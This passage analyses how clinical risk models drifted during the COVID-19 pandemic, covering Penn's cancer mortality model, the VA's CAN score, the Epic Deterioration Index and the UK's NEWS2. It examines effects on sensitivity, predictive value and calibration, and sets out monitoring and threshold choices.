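The model treated untested patients the same way before the pandemic, when they already made up 17.7% of visits. Low scores were probably right for most of them, since someone whose doctor orders no blood test for six months is usually doing well. In 2020, patients also went without tests because they were afraid of infection or because a clinic had cut back. To estimate how often this happened, Parikh and colleagues used pre-pandemic data to fit a second model, which predicted from a patient's background and illnesses whether there would be a recent test. It predicted tests for 81.2% of the later visits, but only 75.9% had one, a difference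 of about 3,600 visits.

The increase in untested visits explains only part of the fall in mean risk. Their share of all visits rose by 6.4 percentage points, and they scored an average of 12.5 points lower than visits with tests. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 points of the total 2.2-point fall.

Most of the rest comes from patients who did have tests, whose average score fell from 16% to 14%. The small fall in mortality may explain some of this. Less frequent testing may also have contributed, because the model uses the lowest albumin level of the past 180 days, and a patient with two results has fewer chances of a low one than a patient with six. Parikh and colleagues do not report the number of tests per patient, so this second explanation is a guess.

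They also blame telemedicine, but the evidence for that is weak. The program calculates each score on the Thursday before the visit, from older data, so holding a visit remotely can't lower the score for that visit. It can only affect later scores, for example if the patient has no blood drawn that day. In the second half of 2020, telemedicine visits had an average score of 10.3%, compared with 11.2% for visits in person. Even if telemedicine caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 0.2 of the 2.2 points. The direction of the difference is also doubtful, since one of the paper's figure captions gives telemedicine visits the higher average.

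### Lower sensitivity without a marked loss of accuracy

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), is more cautious. It reports a "substantial and sustained decline" in the identification of high-risk patients, but no marked decline in calibration or in overall discrimination, which the AUROC measures. Its summary lists reduced laboratory testing, but not telemedicine, as a possible cause. The word "sustained" also suggests a slower recovery than the lines in the preprint do.

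A general drop in scores can lower sensitivity while leaving the AUROC unchanged. It would normally also worsen calibration, but Penn's scores were already too high. Mean predicted risk was 1.8 times the observed death rate before the pandemic and 1.7 times afterwards, assuming that Parikh and colleagues counted deaths per visit, as they did scores, so calibration was on average no worse. The 10% threshold had worked partly because the scores were inflated, and when they dropped, some dying patients fell below it.

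How much the missing tests lowered the model's sensitivity depends on how ill the untested patients were. If the additional untested patients were as likely to die as tested patients, and the model would have flagged them at the usual rate had they been tested, it would have lost about 8% of its correct flags, and sensitivity would have fallen from 58.8% to about 54%. The AUROC would have dropped by roughly 0.05, because each of those deaths would rank below almost every tested patient who survived. The journal version reported no marked decline, so the people who skipped tests were probably healthier than average and the true loss smaller. The death rate among untested patients before and after March 2020 would settle this, but the preprint doesn't report it.

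The preprint's drop in sensitivity, from 58.8% to 42.3%, is much larger than that. Some of it may come from how Parikh and colleagues chose patients. They used each patient's first visit in a period and, according to their detailed methods, excluded anyone who appeared in both periods.

This rule affected the two periods differently. Patients who died in 2019 could not have visited a clinic in June 2020, so nearly all of the earlier deaths stayed in the calculation. But the rule removed from the later period everyone a Penn clinic had also seen before March 2020, including long-standing patients who died that autumn. That left at most 7,057 of the 21,961 later patients. Most of them would have been new to the clinics, with short records and few earlier blood tests at Penn. The model would probably have missed more deaths among such patients in any year.

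When Parikh and colleagues used a random visit for each patient instead of the first, sensitivity was higher in both periods and fell less, from 71.5% to 59.8%. This would be expected if short records were part of the problem. The model probably did miss more dying patients during the pandemic, but the preprint's figures are not a reliable measure of how many more.

Parikh later told KFF Health News, for *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. That is plausible, since about 4,300 visits in the later period came within 180 days of the patient's death. If sensitivity fell by 5 percentage points, the model missed about 200 more of these visits than it would have before, and if it fell by the full 16.5 points, about 700. One patient can account for several visits, though, so fewer people would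 be affected. Some oncologists will also have had the conversation without a prompt.

### Who noticed

KFF Health News reports that a "routine tech checkup" uncovered the problem, but doesn't say when the checkup took place. Parikh and colleagues looked back at the records and posted their results in March 2022, almost two years after the number of flags fell. They do not mention any warning from staff in 2020 or any change to the model or its threshold that year. None of the accounts describes anyone noticing the drop at the time.

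KFF Health News also states that the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. That number matches the fall in the share of visits flagged, which measures alert volume, not accuracy.

An oncologist would probably not have noticed the change. In a clinic with 20 visits a day, the model would have flagged five or six patients instead of seven, and nothing on the screen would have shown which patient was missing. Many oncologists would not have identified that patient as at risk of dying either. At City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, 74 doctors and other clinicians had to say, whenever they ordered a new treatment for a patient with a metastatic tumour, whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) found that the clinicians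 had expected only 30% of the deaths that followed. When a model fails to flag a patient whom the oncologist also expects to live, nobody has a reason to report an error.

Counting deaths would have revealed the problem too late. Penn could not know until December 2020 how many of its June 2020 patients had died within 180 days, and it had to wait until the end of June 2021 to know this for the last visits of 2020. If the preprint's trend lines are right, the share of visits flagged had returned to its old trend by the time the results for the June 2020 patients were complete.

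A hospital can immediately count flags and patients without recent tests. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, an interview about a different score, Parikh recommends tracking missing laboratory results and the use of telemedicine as early signs of drift. At Penn, a monthly count would have shown the fall in flagged visits by the end of June 2020. Staff could not have determined from the count alone whether the missing flags mattered, since healthier patients would also have had fewer flags. But it would have given them a reason to review the records of patients without tests while there was still time to talk to those patients.

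Retraining such models on pandemic data, which Parikh and colleagues suggest hospitals consider, could backfire. A model trained on 2020 data would treat a missing blood test as nearly uninformative about a patient's health, which would be wrong once routine testing resumed. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help the untested patients, because they scored about 1.5%, and a threshold low enough to flag them would flag nearly everyone else too.

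City of Hope's own mortality model makes a prediction only when new results arrive from certain laboratory tests, so a patient who stops having those tests gets no new score instead of a falsely reassuring one. Even so, Zachariah and colleagues report that the model's AUROC across all patients fell in late spring 2020, when the centre was postponing visits or moving them to telemedicine, and rose again over the summer. They saw no clear pattern among patients with metastatic tumours, perhaps because that group changed less. The model was running silently at the time, so no doctor saw its scores.

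## The Veterans Health Administration's score for 5 million patients

The number of alerts rose at Michigan and the number of flags fell at Penn, so a simple count could have shown in both places that something had changed. The Veterans Health Administration, the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), uses its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to rank more than 5 million veterans in primary care by their risk of hospitalisation or death. Several VA offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. That group makes up a tenth of patients every week, however healthy or ill veterans are, so counting high-risk patients would not show a change.

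### From a probability to a rank

CAN version 2.5 is a logistic regression, like the first version of Epic's sepsis model. It uses a veteran's background, illnesses, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs and recent use of health care. The VA fitted it to records from 2016 and began using it in January 2019. Each week, the model estimates a veteran's probability of hospitalisation, of death, and of either one, within 90 days and within a year (Bhalla and Fawcett, 2023, *Frailty Trends in an Older Veteran Subpopulation*). The program then ranks veterans on each of the six probabilities and converts the ranks to percentiles from 0 to 99. A veteran with a score of 90 has a higher predicted risk than about 90% of the others.

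The score ranks patients, and their risk rises much more steeply near the top of the ranking. Bhalla and Fawcett give the one-year probability of hospitalisation as about 5% at a score of 50 and 32% to 36% at a score of 95. Among the top five scores, it is as high as 93%.

According to *Preoperative Care Assessment of Need Scores Are Associated With Postoperative Mortality* (2021), the VA reports both the probability and the percentile, but the percentile determines who goes on a list. *A Novel Primary Care Planning Informatics Tool Informed by Data-Driven Multimorbidity Grouping* (Schuttner, Daniels and colleagues, 2025) describes one such list, which shows primary care teams every patient whose score has reached 90 at any time in the past year.

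### Five Decembers

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, tested the 90-day score for hospitalisation or death. Parikh, who led the Penn study, is the senior author. The team took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked who had entered hospital or died by the following March. Version 2.5 wasn't in use for the first three of those Decembers, so they recalculated every score with the model's original weights. This gave them 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans.

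Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, however, the PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without the outcome whom the model flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which they calculate as 18,288 additional false positives. The AUROC was stable, but calibration worsened among the veterans with the highest predicted risks.

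They also report what share of all veterans the model flagged correctly and incorrectly. Per 10,000 veterans, with small differences from rounding, the figures are:

| Score from December | Had the outcome | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 376 | 182 | 817 | 999 | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 388 | 187 | 813 | 1,000 | 48.2% | 18.7% |
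| 2018 | 389 | 184 | 815 | 999 | 47.4% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 313 | 157 | 842 | 999 | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 297 | 142 | 857 | 999 | 48.0% | 14.3% |

Fewer veterans had the outcome in 2020 than in 2016, but the model identified almost the same proportion of those who did in each year.

### What a rarer outcome does to a fixed tenth

Because the model always flags a tenth of patients, the general formula for the PPV shrinks to

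PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / 0.10

For the 2016 scores, the PPV is 0.484 × 0.0376 / 0.10, or 18.2%. If sensitivity had stayed at 48.4% while prevalence fell to 2.97%, the PPV would have been 14.4%. Nearly all of the four-point fall was therefore due to the outcome becoming rarer, and the rest was due to a tiny loss of sensitivity.

The extra false positives have the same cause. A fall in prevalence did not change specificity on the invented ward, where the threshold was a fixed probability, but it lowers specificity when the threshold is a percentile. This is because the list must always include the same share of patients. Per 10,000 veterans, the list included 40 fewer people who went on to have the outcome and 40 more who did not. Even if sensitivity had not changed, the false positive rate would have risen from 8.5% to 8.8%.

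A perfect model, one that flagged every veteran who had the outcome, would have had a PPV of 37.6% for the 2016 scores and 29.7% for the 2020 scores, a fall of eight points compared with the real model's four. To keep its PPV at 18%, the real model would have had to become much better than it was when new, raising its sensitivity from 48% to about 61%.

Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted markedly, mostly between the 2019 and 2020 scores, including office visits, telehealth, hospital stays, blood pressure and albumin. They then refitted the model to the 2016 data without these inputs, first by category and then all together. The drift was no smaller on any measure, yet their abstract names such variables as "significant contributors to drift". They do not explain why removing the inputs did not help, but it was probably because cases had become rarer.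 Any model that flags a tenth of patients and finds about half of the cases will lose a fifth of its PPV when cases become a fifth rarer, whatever its inputs are.

In the table's last step, from the 2019 to the 2020 scores, prevalence fell slightly and explains only about half of the drop in PPV. The other half comes from a fall in sensitivity from 50.2% to 48.0%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the model missed about 3,500 veterans whom it would have flagged at the earlier sensitivity. Their confidence interval for the change in sensitivity includes zero, but they calculated it from samples smaller than the full population and say that this makes it too wide. With about 163,000 cases in the final year, a change of 2.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

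The shifted inputs could well have contributed to the lower sensitivity. A veteran with heart failure who avoided hospitals through 2020 would have had fewer recent admissions on record by December and might have dropped out of the top tenth, much as Penn's untested patients dropped below its threshold. But sensitivity only fell to about its 2016 and 2017 level, and nobody has explained why it was higher in 2019.

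### A fall that began too early

Most of the decline came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, when the PPV fell from 18.4% to 15.7%. Kolla and colleagues compare 2016 with 2018 to measure change before the pandemic, and 2019 with 2020 to measure change during it. Neither comparison includes this drop, which appears only in their overall figure for 2016 to 2020.

The pandemic can explain some of that drop, since the 90 days after the December 2019 scores ran into late March 2020. MDedge's *Non–COVID-19 VA Hospital Admissions Drop During the Pandemic* reports that VA hospitals admitted 42% fewer patients from 11 March to 21 April than in the six weeks before. At most 20 of the 90 days came after 11 March, and losing 42% of admissions for 20 days would cut the outcome by about 9%, less than half of the 20% by which it fell.

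Much of the remainder may be due to the MISSION Act, a law that took effect in mid-2019 and reorganised the care veterans receive outside the VA. Axon, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Veteran hospitalizations and associated readmissions and emergency department visits*, found that admissions to VA hospitals rose until then and declined afterwards, while stays that the VA paid for in community hospitals grew faster than before. Community hospitals accounted for 25% of the stays they studied in January 2016 and 54% in December 2021. Hahn, Naiditch and colleagues (2025), in *Intensive Care Unit Admissions Purchased or Delivered by Veterans*, report that veterans' intensive care admissions fell by 21.3% at VA hospitals from 2019 to 2023 and rose by 46.8% in the community.

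If the study counted only stays in VA hospitals, a veteran whom the model flagged and who was then admitted to a community hospital with heart failure would count as a false positive. Kolla and colleagues don't specify which stays they counted. *Use of General Primary Care, Specialized Primary Care*, which used the score to select high-risk veterans in 2015, describes it as predicting hospitalisation within the VA, so they may have counted only VA stays. In that case, some of the drift would be an error in recording the outcome, and the model would have been more accurate than it appeared. Recounting the outcomes with community stays included would show whether this happened.

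Because the study used December scores, it also has none from the spring or summer of 2020. If sensitivity had stayed the same and the outcome had become 42% rarer than in the previous winter, the PPV in those months would have been about 9%. This is a crude guess, because the fall in admissions may not have lasted a full 90 days and COVID-19 itself caused deaths.

### A rank read as a risk

Whether the model failed depends on what a flag is supposed to mean. Strictly, it means that a veteran is among the 10% with the highest predicted risk. By that definition, the flag worked about as well in 2020 as in 2016. Flagged veterans were 4.8 times as likely as the average veteran to have the outcome with both years' scores.

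Users often read the flag as a specific level of risk. Schuttner and colleagues describe the 90th percentile as corresponding to roughly a 25% risk of hospitalisation. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations* warns that the score should be read as a percentile and "not as an absolute risk", then converts a score of 80 to a 13.6% probability of admission within a year. These conversions are useful, but they become inaccurate when hospitalisation becomes rarer, because the same score then corresponds to a lower risk.

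The model's predicted probabilities for December 2020 were about a quarter too high on average. The mean predicted risk was 3.7% for both the December 2016 and December 2020 scores, but the share of veterans who had the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The poor calibration that Kolla and colleagues found in the top tenth largely reflects the same fall in PPV, because the flagged veterans are the top tenth and the observed frequency of the outcome in that group is the PPV.

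The score still ranked patients fairly well, but its predicted probabilities became inaccurate. Most of the reported drift comes from assuming that a given rank always corresponds to the same risk.

Counting flags would not have revealed any of this, because the flagged share stayed between 9.99% and 10.00% in all five years. Schuttner and colleagues give the usual load of a full-time VA primary care clinician as 1,200 patients, so an average clinician would have had about 120 flagged patients. In the first year of the study, about 22 of them would have entered hospital or died within 90 days, compared with about 17 in the last year. A clinician is unlikely to notice five fewer bad outcomes over three months, and even less likely to attribute the difference to the score.

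Other VA models have the same limitation. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) describes REACH VET, a suicide-prevention program whose model flags the 0.1% of veterans with the highest predicted risk. The length of that list depends on how many veterans there are, not on how many are in danger.

A fixed share does keep the workload predictable, so a sudden wave of illness cannot produce the flood of alerts that Michigan's nurses faced. A clinic with enough staff to give extra attention to a tenth of its patients needs a ranking, and a lower PPV in a quieter year does not mean the clinic chose the wrong tenth.

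The VA could have tracked the change in positive predictive value (PPV) using only its data on admissions and deaths. As long as sensitivity stays the same, the PPV is about 4.8 times the current outcome rate, so when the rate drops from 3.8% to 3.0%, the PPV drops from about 18% to about 14%. Staff would have had to wait 90 days for the outcomes and check the sensitivity from time to time, but this calculation would have shown the largest fall by the spring of 2020.

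### The palliative care measure

Several VA offices also use the high-risk group as the denominator of a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who have had a palliative care visit. These visits aim to relieve symptoms and help seriously ill people plan for what is ahead. Kolla and colleagues calculated an adapted version of the measure for three years. The last two rows below follow from their figures.

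| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk veterans with a palliative care visit (the measure) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| False positives among all high-risk veterans | 81.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| False positives among high-risk veterans with a visit | 61.2% | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Visit rate among true positives | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Visit rate among false positives | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

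The measure hardly changed, even though it now covered a different group of people. In the interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Parikh says this could mislead policymakers into believing that the quality of care is stable or improving. The interview's summary of key points goes further and refers to "false-positive palliative care referrals", which suggests that the score sent the wrong veterans to palliative care. The study doesn't show that the score prompted any of these visits.

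The last two rows suggest a milder conclusion, that care did not change much between 2018 and 2020. Veterans who were about to enter hospital or die received palliative care about as often in both years, and so did the other flagged veterans. If the patients of 2020 had received visits at the 2018 rates, false positives would have made up 68% of those with a visit, close to the 69.1% that Kolla and colleagues found. An official who concluded from the measure that care had changed little would have been roughly right.

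The same calculation gives 2.7% for the measure in 2020, down from 2.9%, although the VA had not changed how it treated patients. If funding depended on such a small difference, the VA would penalise its clinics because fewer veterans had fallen ill. Parikh recommends pausing such measures during a disruption.

The measure was also imprecise from the start. Before the pandemic, four in five of the veterans it counted neither went into hospital nor died in the following 90 days. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations* notes that many veterans without a life-threatening disease have high scores because of serious mental illness or frequent admissions. A veteran with advanced cancer who stays out of hospital for 90 days is a false positive by the study's definition, though palliative care may suit that patient very well.

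Researchers have had similar trouble using the score to follow patients over time. Bhalla and Fawcett followed 3,532 veterans in Phoenix, all in their early seventies, whose score for one-year mortality was at least 75 in February 2019. The veterans' average score fell by 4.9 points over the next year and rose by 0.2 in the first year of the pandemic, and Bhalla and Fawcett conclude that frailty increased. But people chosen for a high score tend to score lower the next time, so the average would probably have dropped sharply and then levelled off even without a pandemic. Because the score is a percentile, it also cannot show a decline that all veterans share, since their ranks would stay the same.

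### What the VA could have changed

For small, frequent shifts, Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration, which adjusts the model's output without changing its weights. For large and lasting shifts, such as the growth of telehealth, they recommend retraining on newer data. They also mention moving the threshold, dropping inputs that are no longer useful, and updating the model continually.

Recalibration would correct the probabilities but not change the list, because the usual methods keep patients in the same order. Suppose a veteran at the 92nd percentile has a predicted risk of 15%, and recalibration lowers it to 12%. Everyone else's risk comes down too, so the veteran stays at the 92nd percentile and on the list, and the PPV doesn't change. Kolla and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Recalibration would still help clinicians who look at the probability as well as the percentile.

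Retraining can change how the model ranks patients, so it might have recovered the sensitivity lost in 2020. It would have been very unlikely to restore the old PPV, because that would have required a sensitivity of 61%, and the model's sensitivity was only 48% on data from the year it was trained on. Removing the shifted inputs made no difference in the researchers' test.

The remaining option is to change the threshold. The VA could flag the top 5% instead of the top 10%, which would raise the PPV but miss more of the veterans who go on to need care. Or it could define high risk as a set probability, say 10% within 90 days. The list would then shrink when veterans were healthier, so staff could learn something from its length. It would also grow in a bad winter, perhaps beyond what they could handle. This only works if the VA keeps the probabilities up to date. The model's mean predicted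 risk was the same in December 2016 and December 2020, so without recalibration the list might not have shrunk much.

The last outcomes in the study date from March 2021. The researchers analysed the data between January 2023 and December 2024 and published in August 2025, more than four years after the drift they describe. They don't mention anyone at the VA noticing it at the time. Parikh says in the interview that corrective action too often comes only after retrospective studies like this one. By the time of publication, a newer version of the score, CAN 3.0, already existed, but the study did not test it.

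## Deterioration scores applied to a new disease

When the pandemic began, Michigan, Penn and the VA were using their models for purposes unrelated to COVID-19. In spring 2020, hospitals also turned to two scores to judge which COVID-19 patients were getting worse. The Epic Deterioration Index is a commercial American model, and the UK's National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), is a points table that a nurse can add up by hand. Developers had finished both before the virus existed.

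### The Epic Deterioration Index in spring 2020

Epic built the index from more than 130,000 hospital stays at three health care organisations between 2012 and 2016. The index scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A high score is meant to indicate that the patient will need an emergency team, resuscitation or intensive care, or will die, within 12 to 38 hours. The index uses age, vital signs, common blood tests and nurses' assessments, including whether the patient needs oxygen.

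Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*, published on 22 April 2020, announced that hundreds of hospitals were using the index. Epic had enlisted Stanford Health Care and others to validate the index for COVID-19, and said many organisations had already finished their own validation. Two days later, KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* summarised a report by the news site STAT. STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill, while many were still struggling to validate it. Epic's count covers use for any patient, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

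Stanford's head of clinical AI integration told KFF Health News, for its article *Coronavirus tests the value of artificial intelligence in medicine*, that the hospital was not using AI to manage COVID-19 inpatients. The expected surge had not come, so Stanford lacked the data to check whether such a tool worked.

Epic (2020) reported that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients by 18 May, and that the company had released an update to help them measure the index's performance on these patients. Epic also reported that at one organisation, Parkview Health, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours in advance in over 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator. Epic presented this as a success, but well over half of these patients may have had no such warning. The announcement doesn't give the number of patients.

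Doctors had little other information for judging the score. Two physicians whose hospitals displayed it on every inpatient's chart wrote in Undark's *Amid a Pandemic, a Health Care Algorithm Shows Promise and Peril* (2021) that Epic had told them the inputs and roughly how much each one influenced the score, but had not given them the equations or the underlying data. By May 2021, they knew of only two peer-reviewed studies of the index.

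### What a high or low score meant at Michigan

Michigan had calculated the index for all its inpatients since late 2018 but had not shown the scores to clinicians, so the scores could not have affected patients' care or outcomes. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee that paused the sepsis alerts, led the evaluation.

*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) studied 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients admitted between 9 March and 20 May 2020. It left out 215 stays in which the patient went straight to intensive care, because no early warning was needed. In 103 of the 392 stays (26%), the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84).

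The team's intensive care doctors helped choose a high threshold, 68.8, to pick out patients likely to need intensive care. The score reached it at some point in 14% of stays, and 74% of those patients deteriorated. This meant about 40 correct warnings and 14 false alarms, a precision few ward alerts can match. But sensitivity was only 39%, so the score never reached the threshold in about 63 of the 103 stays in which patients deteriorated. A high score was a good reason to see a patient at once, but staff could not assume that a patient without one was safe.

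The PPV of 74% was also high largely because so many patients with the disease deteriorated. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 30% in a group where 5% of patients deteriorate.

The median time from first reaching the threshold to deterioration was 24 hours, but a quarter of the warnings came 1.4 hours or less before deterioration, which left little time to respond. Another quarter came at least 83 hours before, long enough that a nurse might have concluded the alarm was false.

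Hospitals short of beds also wanted to know which patients they could safely move to a field hospital or send home. Singh and colleagues studied 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated, of whom 55 (19%) later did. The highest score from the first 48 hours predicted this poorly, with an AUROC of 0.65. Among patients whose scores had stayed below a low threshold of 37.9, 10% later deteriorated, compared with 19% of the whole group. A one-in-ten chance of needing intensive care is still a high risk for a field hospital to accept. Singh and colleagues advise against stepping down care based on the index alone. They also found it of limited use for the great majority of patients, whose highest scores fell between the two thresholds.

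These figures may slightly overstate the score's performance, because the researchers chose both thresholds using the same patients they tested them on. In the early results the team circulated in April 2020, based on 174 patients, the high threshold was 64.8. The score also fluctuates from one 15-minute reading to the next, partly because it uses only the latest value of each input. When read as a probability, the score overestimated risk, so a patient with a score of 60 had a less than 60% risk.

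It is harder to determine whether COVID-19 made the index less accurate, because nobody had published an independent evaluation of it for any other disease. Singh and colleagues compare their Michigan AUROC of 0.79 with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.82 for similar scores in patients without COVID-19. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, later tested the index on 13,737 patients. They rated its discrimination acceptable when they judged each score separately, but poor when they judged each stay as a whole. The Michigan figure is for whole stays, so the index seems to have ranked COVID-19 patients there at least as well as it ranked a broader mix of patients elsewhere. The two studies come from different hospitals, but neither suggests that COVID-19 made the index less accurate.

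Deterioration scores use signs such as fast breathing and failing kidneys, which are bad whatever the cause, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model depended on fever being a sign of one particular kind of illness. Some models built specifically for COVID-19 reported much higher accuracy, but often from very little data. Singh and colleagues mention one with an AUROC of 0.95 that was built and tested on 133 patients with 75 inputs, and they suspect that such models had fitted the quirks of small samples.

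### How NEWS2 counts oxygen

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, launched the National Early Warning Score in 2012 and revised it in December 2017. NHS England requires all acute hospitals to use it. The score's developers tested the original version on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 admissions to one UK hospital. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) reports that the score did better than 33 other early warning scores at identifying patients who, within 24 hours, would have a cardiac arrest, go to intensive care unexpectedly or die.

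Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a nurse scores each of six measurements from 0 to 3, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Thresholds on the total, which is not a probability, determine how staff should respond. At 5 or 6, a doctor or specially trained nurse should review the patient urgently, and staff should repeat the measurements at least every hour. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills should come, and staff should monitor the patient continuously. A patient who scores 3 on any single measurement should also get an urgent review.

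A patient on oxygen scores the same 2 points whether they receive a low flow through a nasal tube or the full flow through a mask. The table shows six hours of readings for a hypothetical 58-year-old man with COVID-19 on a general ward, with the points for each reading in brackets.

| | 8 am | 11 am | 2 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen supply, litres a minute | 2 (2) | 6 (2) | 15 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% (1) | 94% (1) | 94% (1) |
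| Breaths a minute | 21 (2) | 22 (2) | 24 (2) |
| Pulse | 86 (0) | 90 (0) | 96 (1) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 128 (0) | 124 (0) | 122 (0) |
| Temperature | 37.8 °C (0) | 37.9 °C (0) | 37.9 °C (0) |
| Consciousness | alert (0) | alert (0) | alert (0) |
| **Total** | **5** | **5** | **6** |

The man now needs more than seven times as much oxygen as he did at 8 am, and the ward has almost no more to give him. His NEWS2 score has risen by one point, because of his pulse. He is still in the band that called for a review at 8 am, and a doctor has probably already seen him. Under the College's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (March 2020), staff should call someone when a score of 5 or 6 is "new for the patient", so a nurse could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

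The extra oxygen hides the patient's decline by keeping his saturation at 94%. On 2 litres a minute, it might have dropped below 92% and scored the full 3 points. The total can even fall as a patient gets worse. If the nurse turned up the oxygen until his saturation reached 96%, his score would drop by a point.

The score also stops counting at the bottom of the scale. A saturation of 91% earns 3 points, and so does one of 80%.

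Since 2017, the NEWS2 chart has included a space for the oxygen flow in litres per minute and the type of mask, but neither affects the total score. The College wanted a simple score that used measurements every hospital already took. It also recommended that staff experienced in high-flow oxygen or breathing machines manage the patients who needed them, usually in a higher-dependency area. Under that arrangement, scoring oxygen only as yes or no does limited harm, because the patients who need the most oxygen are watched more closely elsewhere. But in spring 2020, many COVID-19 patients were on general wards without lung specialists.

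COVID-19 also produced many patients like the man in the table. *Trajectories of vital signs in patients with COVID-19* reports that they deteriorated faster than patients with other viral pneumonias, and that their oxygen saturation fell and they needed more oxygen while their other vital signs were only slightly abnormal. In most illnesses, a faster pulse or a fever would raise the total score even if the oxygen points stayed the same, but these patients often lacked those signs.

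### The warning of April 2020

The problem came to light through a referral to the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated safety risks in the NHS in England. HSIB's *Early warning scores to detect deterioration in COVID-19 inpatients* describes a patient whose oxygen saturation fell sharply within half an hour while the NEWS2 total stayed the same, and staff did not get help in time. HSIB also heard that patients who needed rescue had often already scored 5 or more, and that the total then did not reflect their further decline.

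Staff inexperience was part of the problem. Hospitals had moved staff from other specialties to COVID-19 wards, and some hospitals trained them to spot deterioration using early warning scores alone. According to HSIB, an unchanged total score sometimes falsely reassured staff who were less used to acutely ill patients.

The College's March guidance did not mention a rising need for oxygen. On 14 April 2020, after HSIB contacted it, the College put a statement on its website. A version dated 1 July, *NEWS2 and deterioration in COVID-19* (Royal College of Physicians, 2020), tells staff that "ANY increase" in a patient's need for oxygen is a reason to call a clinician qualified to decide on further care. Staff should repeat the measurements at least hourly until that person arrives. The nurse should therefore have called about the man in the table at 11 am, when his total was still 5.

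The College left the NEWS2 points unchanged and didn't tell staff to stop using the score or to ignore a high total. The override can only lead to more help. The 2017 rules already allowed this, stating that concern about a patient "should always override" the score if a professional thinks more care is necessary. But a nurse on loan from an outpatient clinic may not know that 6 litres of oxygen is a reason for concern. The new advice replaced that judgement with a change that anyone could read off the chart.

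The extra work the rule creates is harder to judge. Taken literally, it calls for a review when a patient goes from 1 litre of oxygen a minute to 2, and the College set no minimum increase. The College based the advice on the experience of its clinical advisers and their colleagues, not on a statistical study. Neither its statement nor the HSIB report gives the number of extra calls or of delays the advice prevented. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine repeated the warning in *NEWS2 and oxygen requirement* (December 2020).

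### How well NEWS2 predicted deterioration

Carr, Bendayan and colleagues (2021) reported the largest test with detailed figures in *Evaluation and improvement of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for COVID-19*. They studied the records of 1,276 patients admitted to King's College Hospital in London in March and April 2020, and used each patient's first measurements after admission to predict who would go to intensive care or die within 14 days. NEWS2 combined with age had a mediocre AUROC of 0.70.

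Adding the oxygen flow rate, the exact oxygen saturation and several blood tests raised the AUROC to 0.735. The improvement held up among 6,237 patients at hospitals elsewhere in England, in Norway and in China, but the new model underestimated risk at most of these sites.

NEWS2's developers had tested how well it predicted outcomes within 24 hours, and nurses recalculate it at least twice a day. A single score on arrival is little guide to a patient's condition ten days later, so an AUROC of 0.70 over two weeks does not show that NEWS2 failed in its normal use. Scott, Tavaré and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology*, studied COVID-19 inpatients at several hospitals in the west of England and found that NEWS2 was best at predicting deaths within two days. The breathing measurements contributed most to its predictions. Zhang,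 Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Prognostic Accuracy of National Early Warning Score 2*, pooled the studies published up to March 2021. They found moderate sensitivity and specificity, with a fairly high rate of false alarms, and concluded that the score might need modifying.

Carr and colleagues used only the first reading, so the small gain from adding the flow rate doesn't show that the oxygen problem was minor. The patients HSIB worried about got worse hours or days after admission, when their need for oxygen rose. A score can rank new arrivals reasonably well and still miss that later deterioration. A study of the problem would have to follow the flow rate and the total score together through each stay, and measure how long patients waited for help after the flow went up.

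### Closed and open scores

Both scores were used for COVID-19 before anyone had tested them properly on patients with the disease. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, recommended NEWS2 for COVID-19 patients in critical care. But for general practice, according to CEBM's *NEWS (or NEWS2) score when assessing possible COVID-19 patients in primary care?*, NICE suggested only that it "may be useful", because there was no direct evidence.

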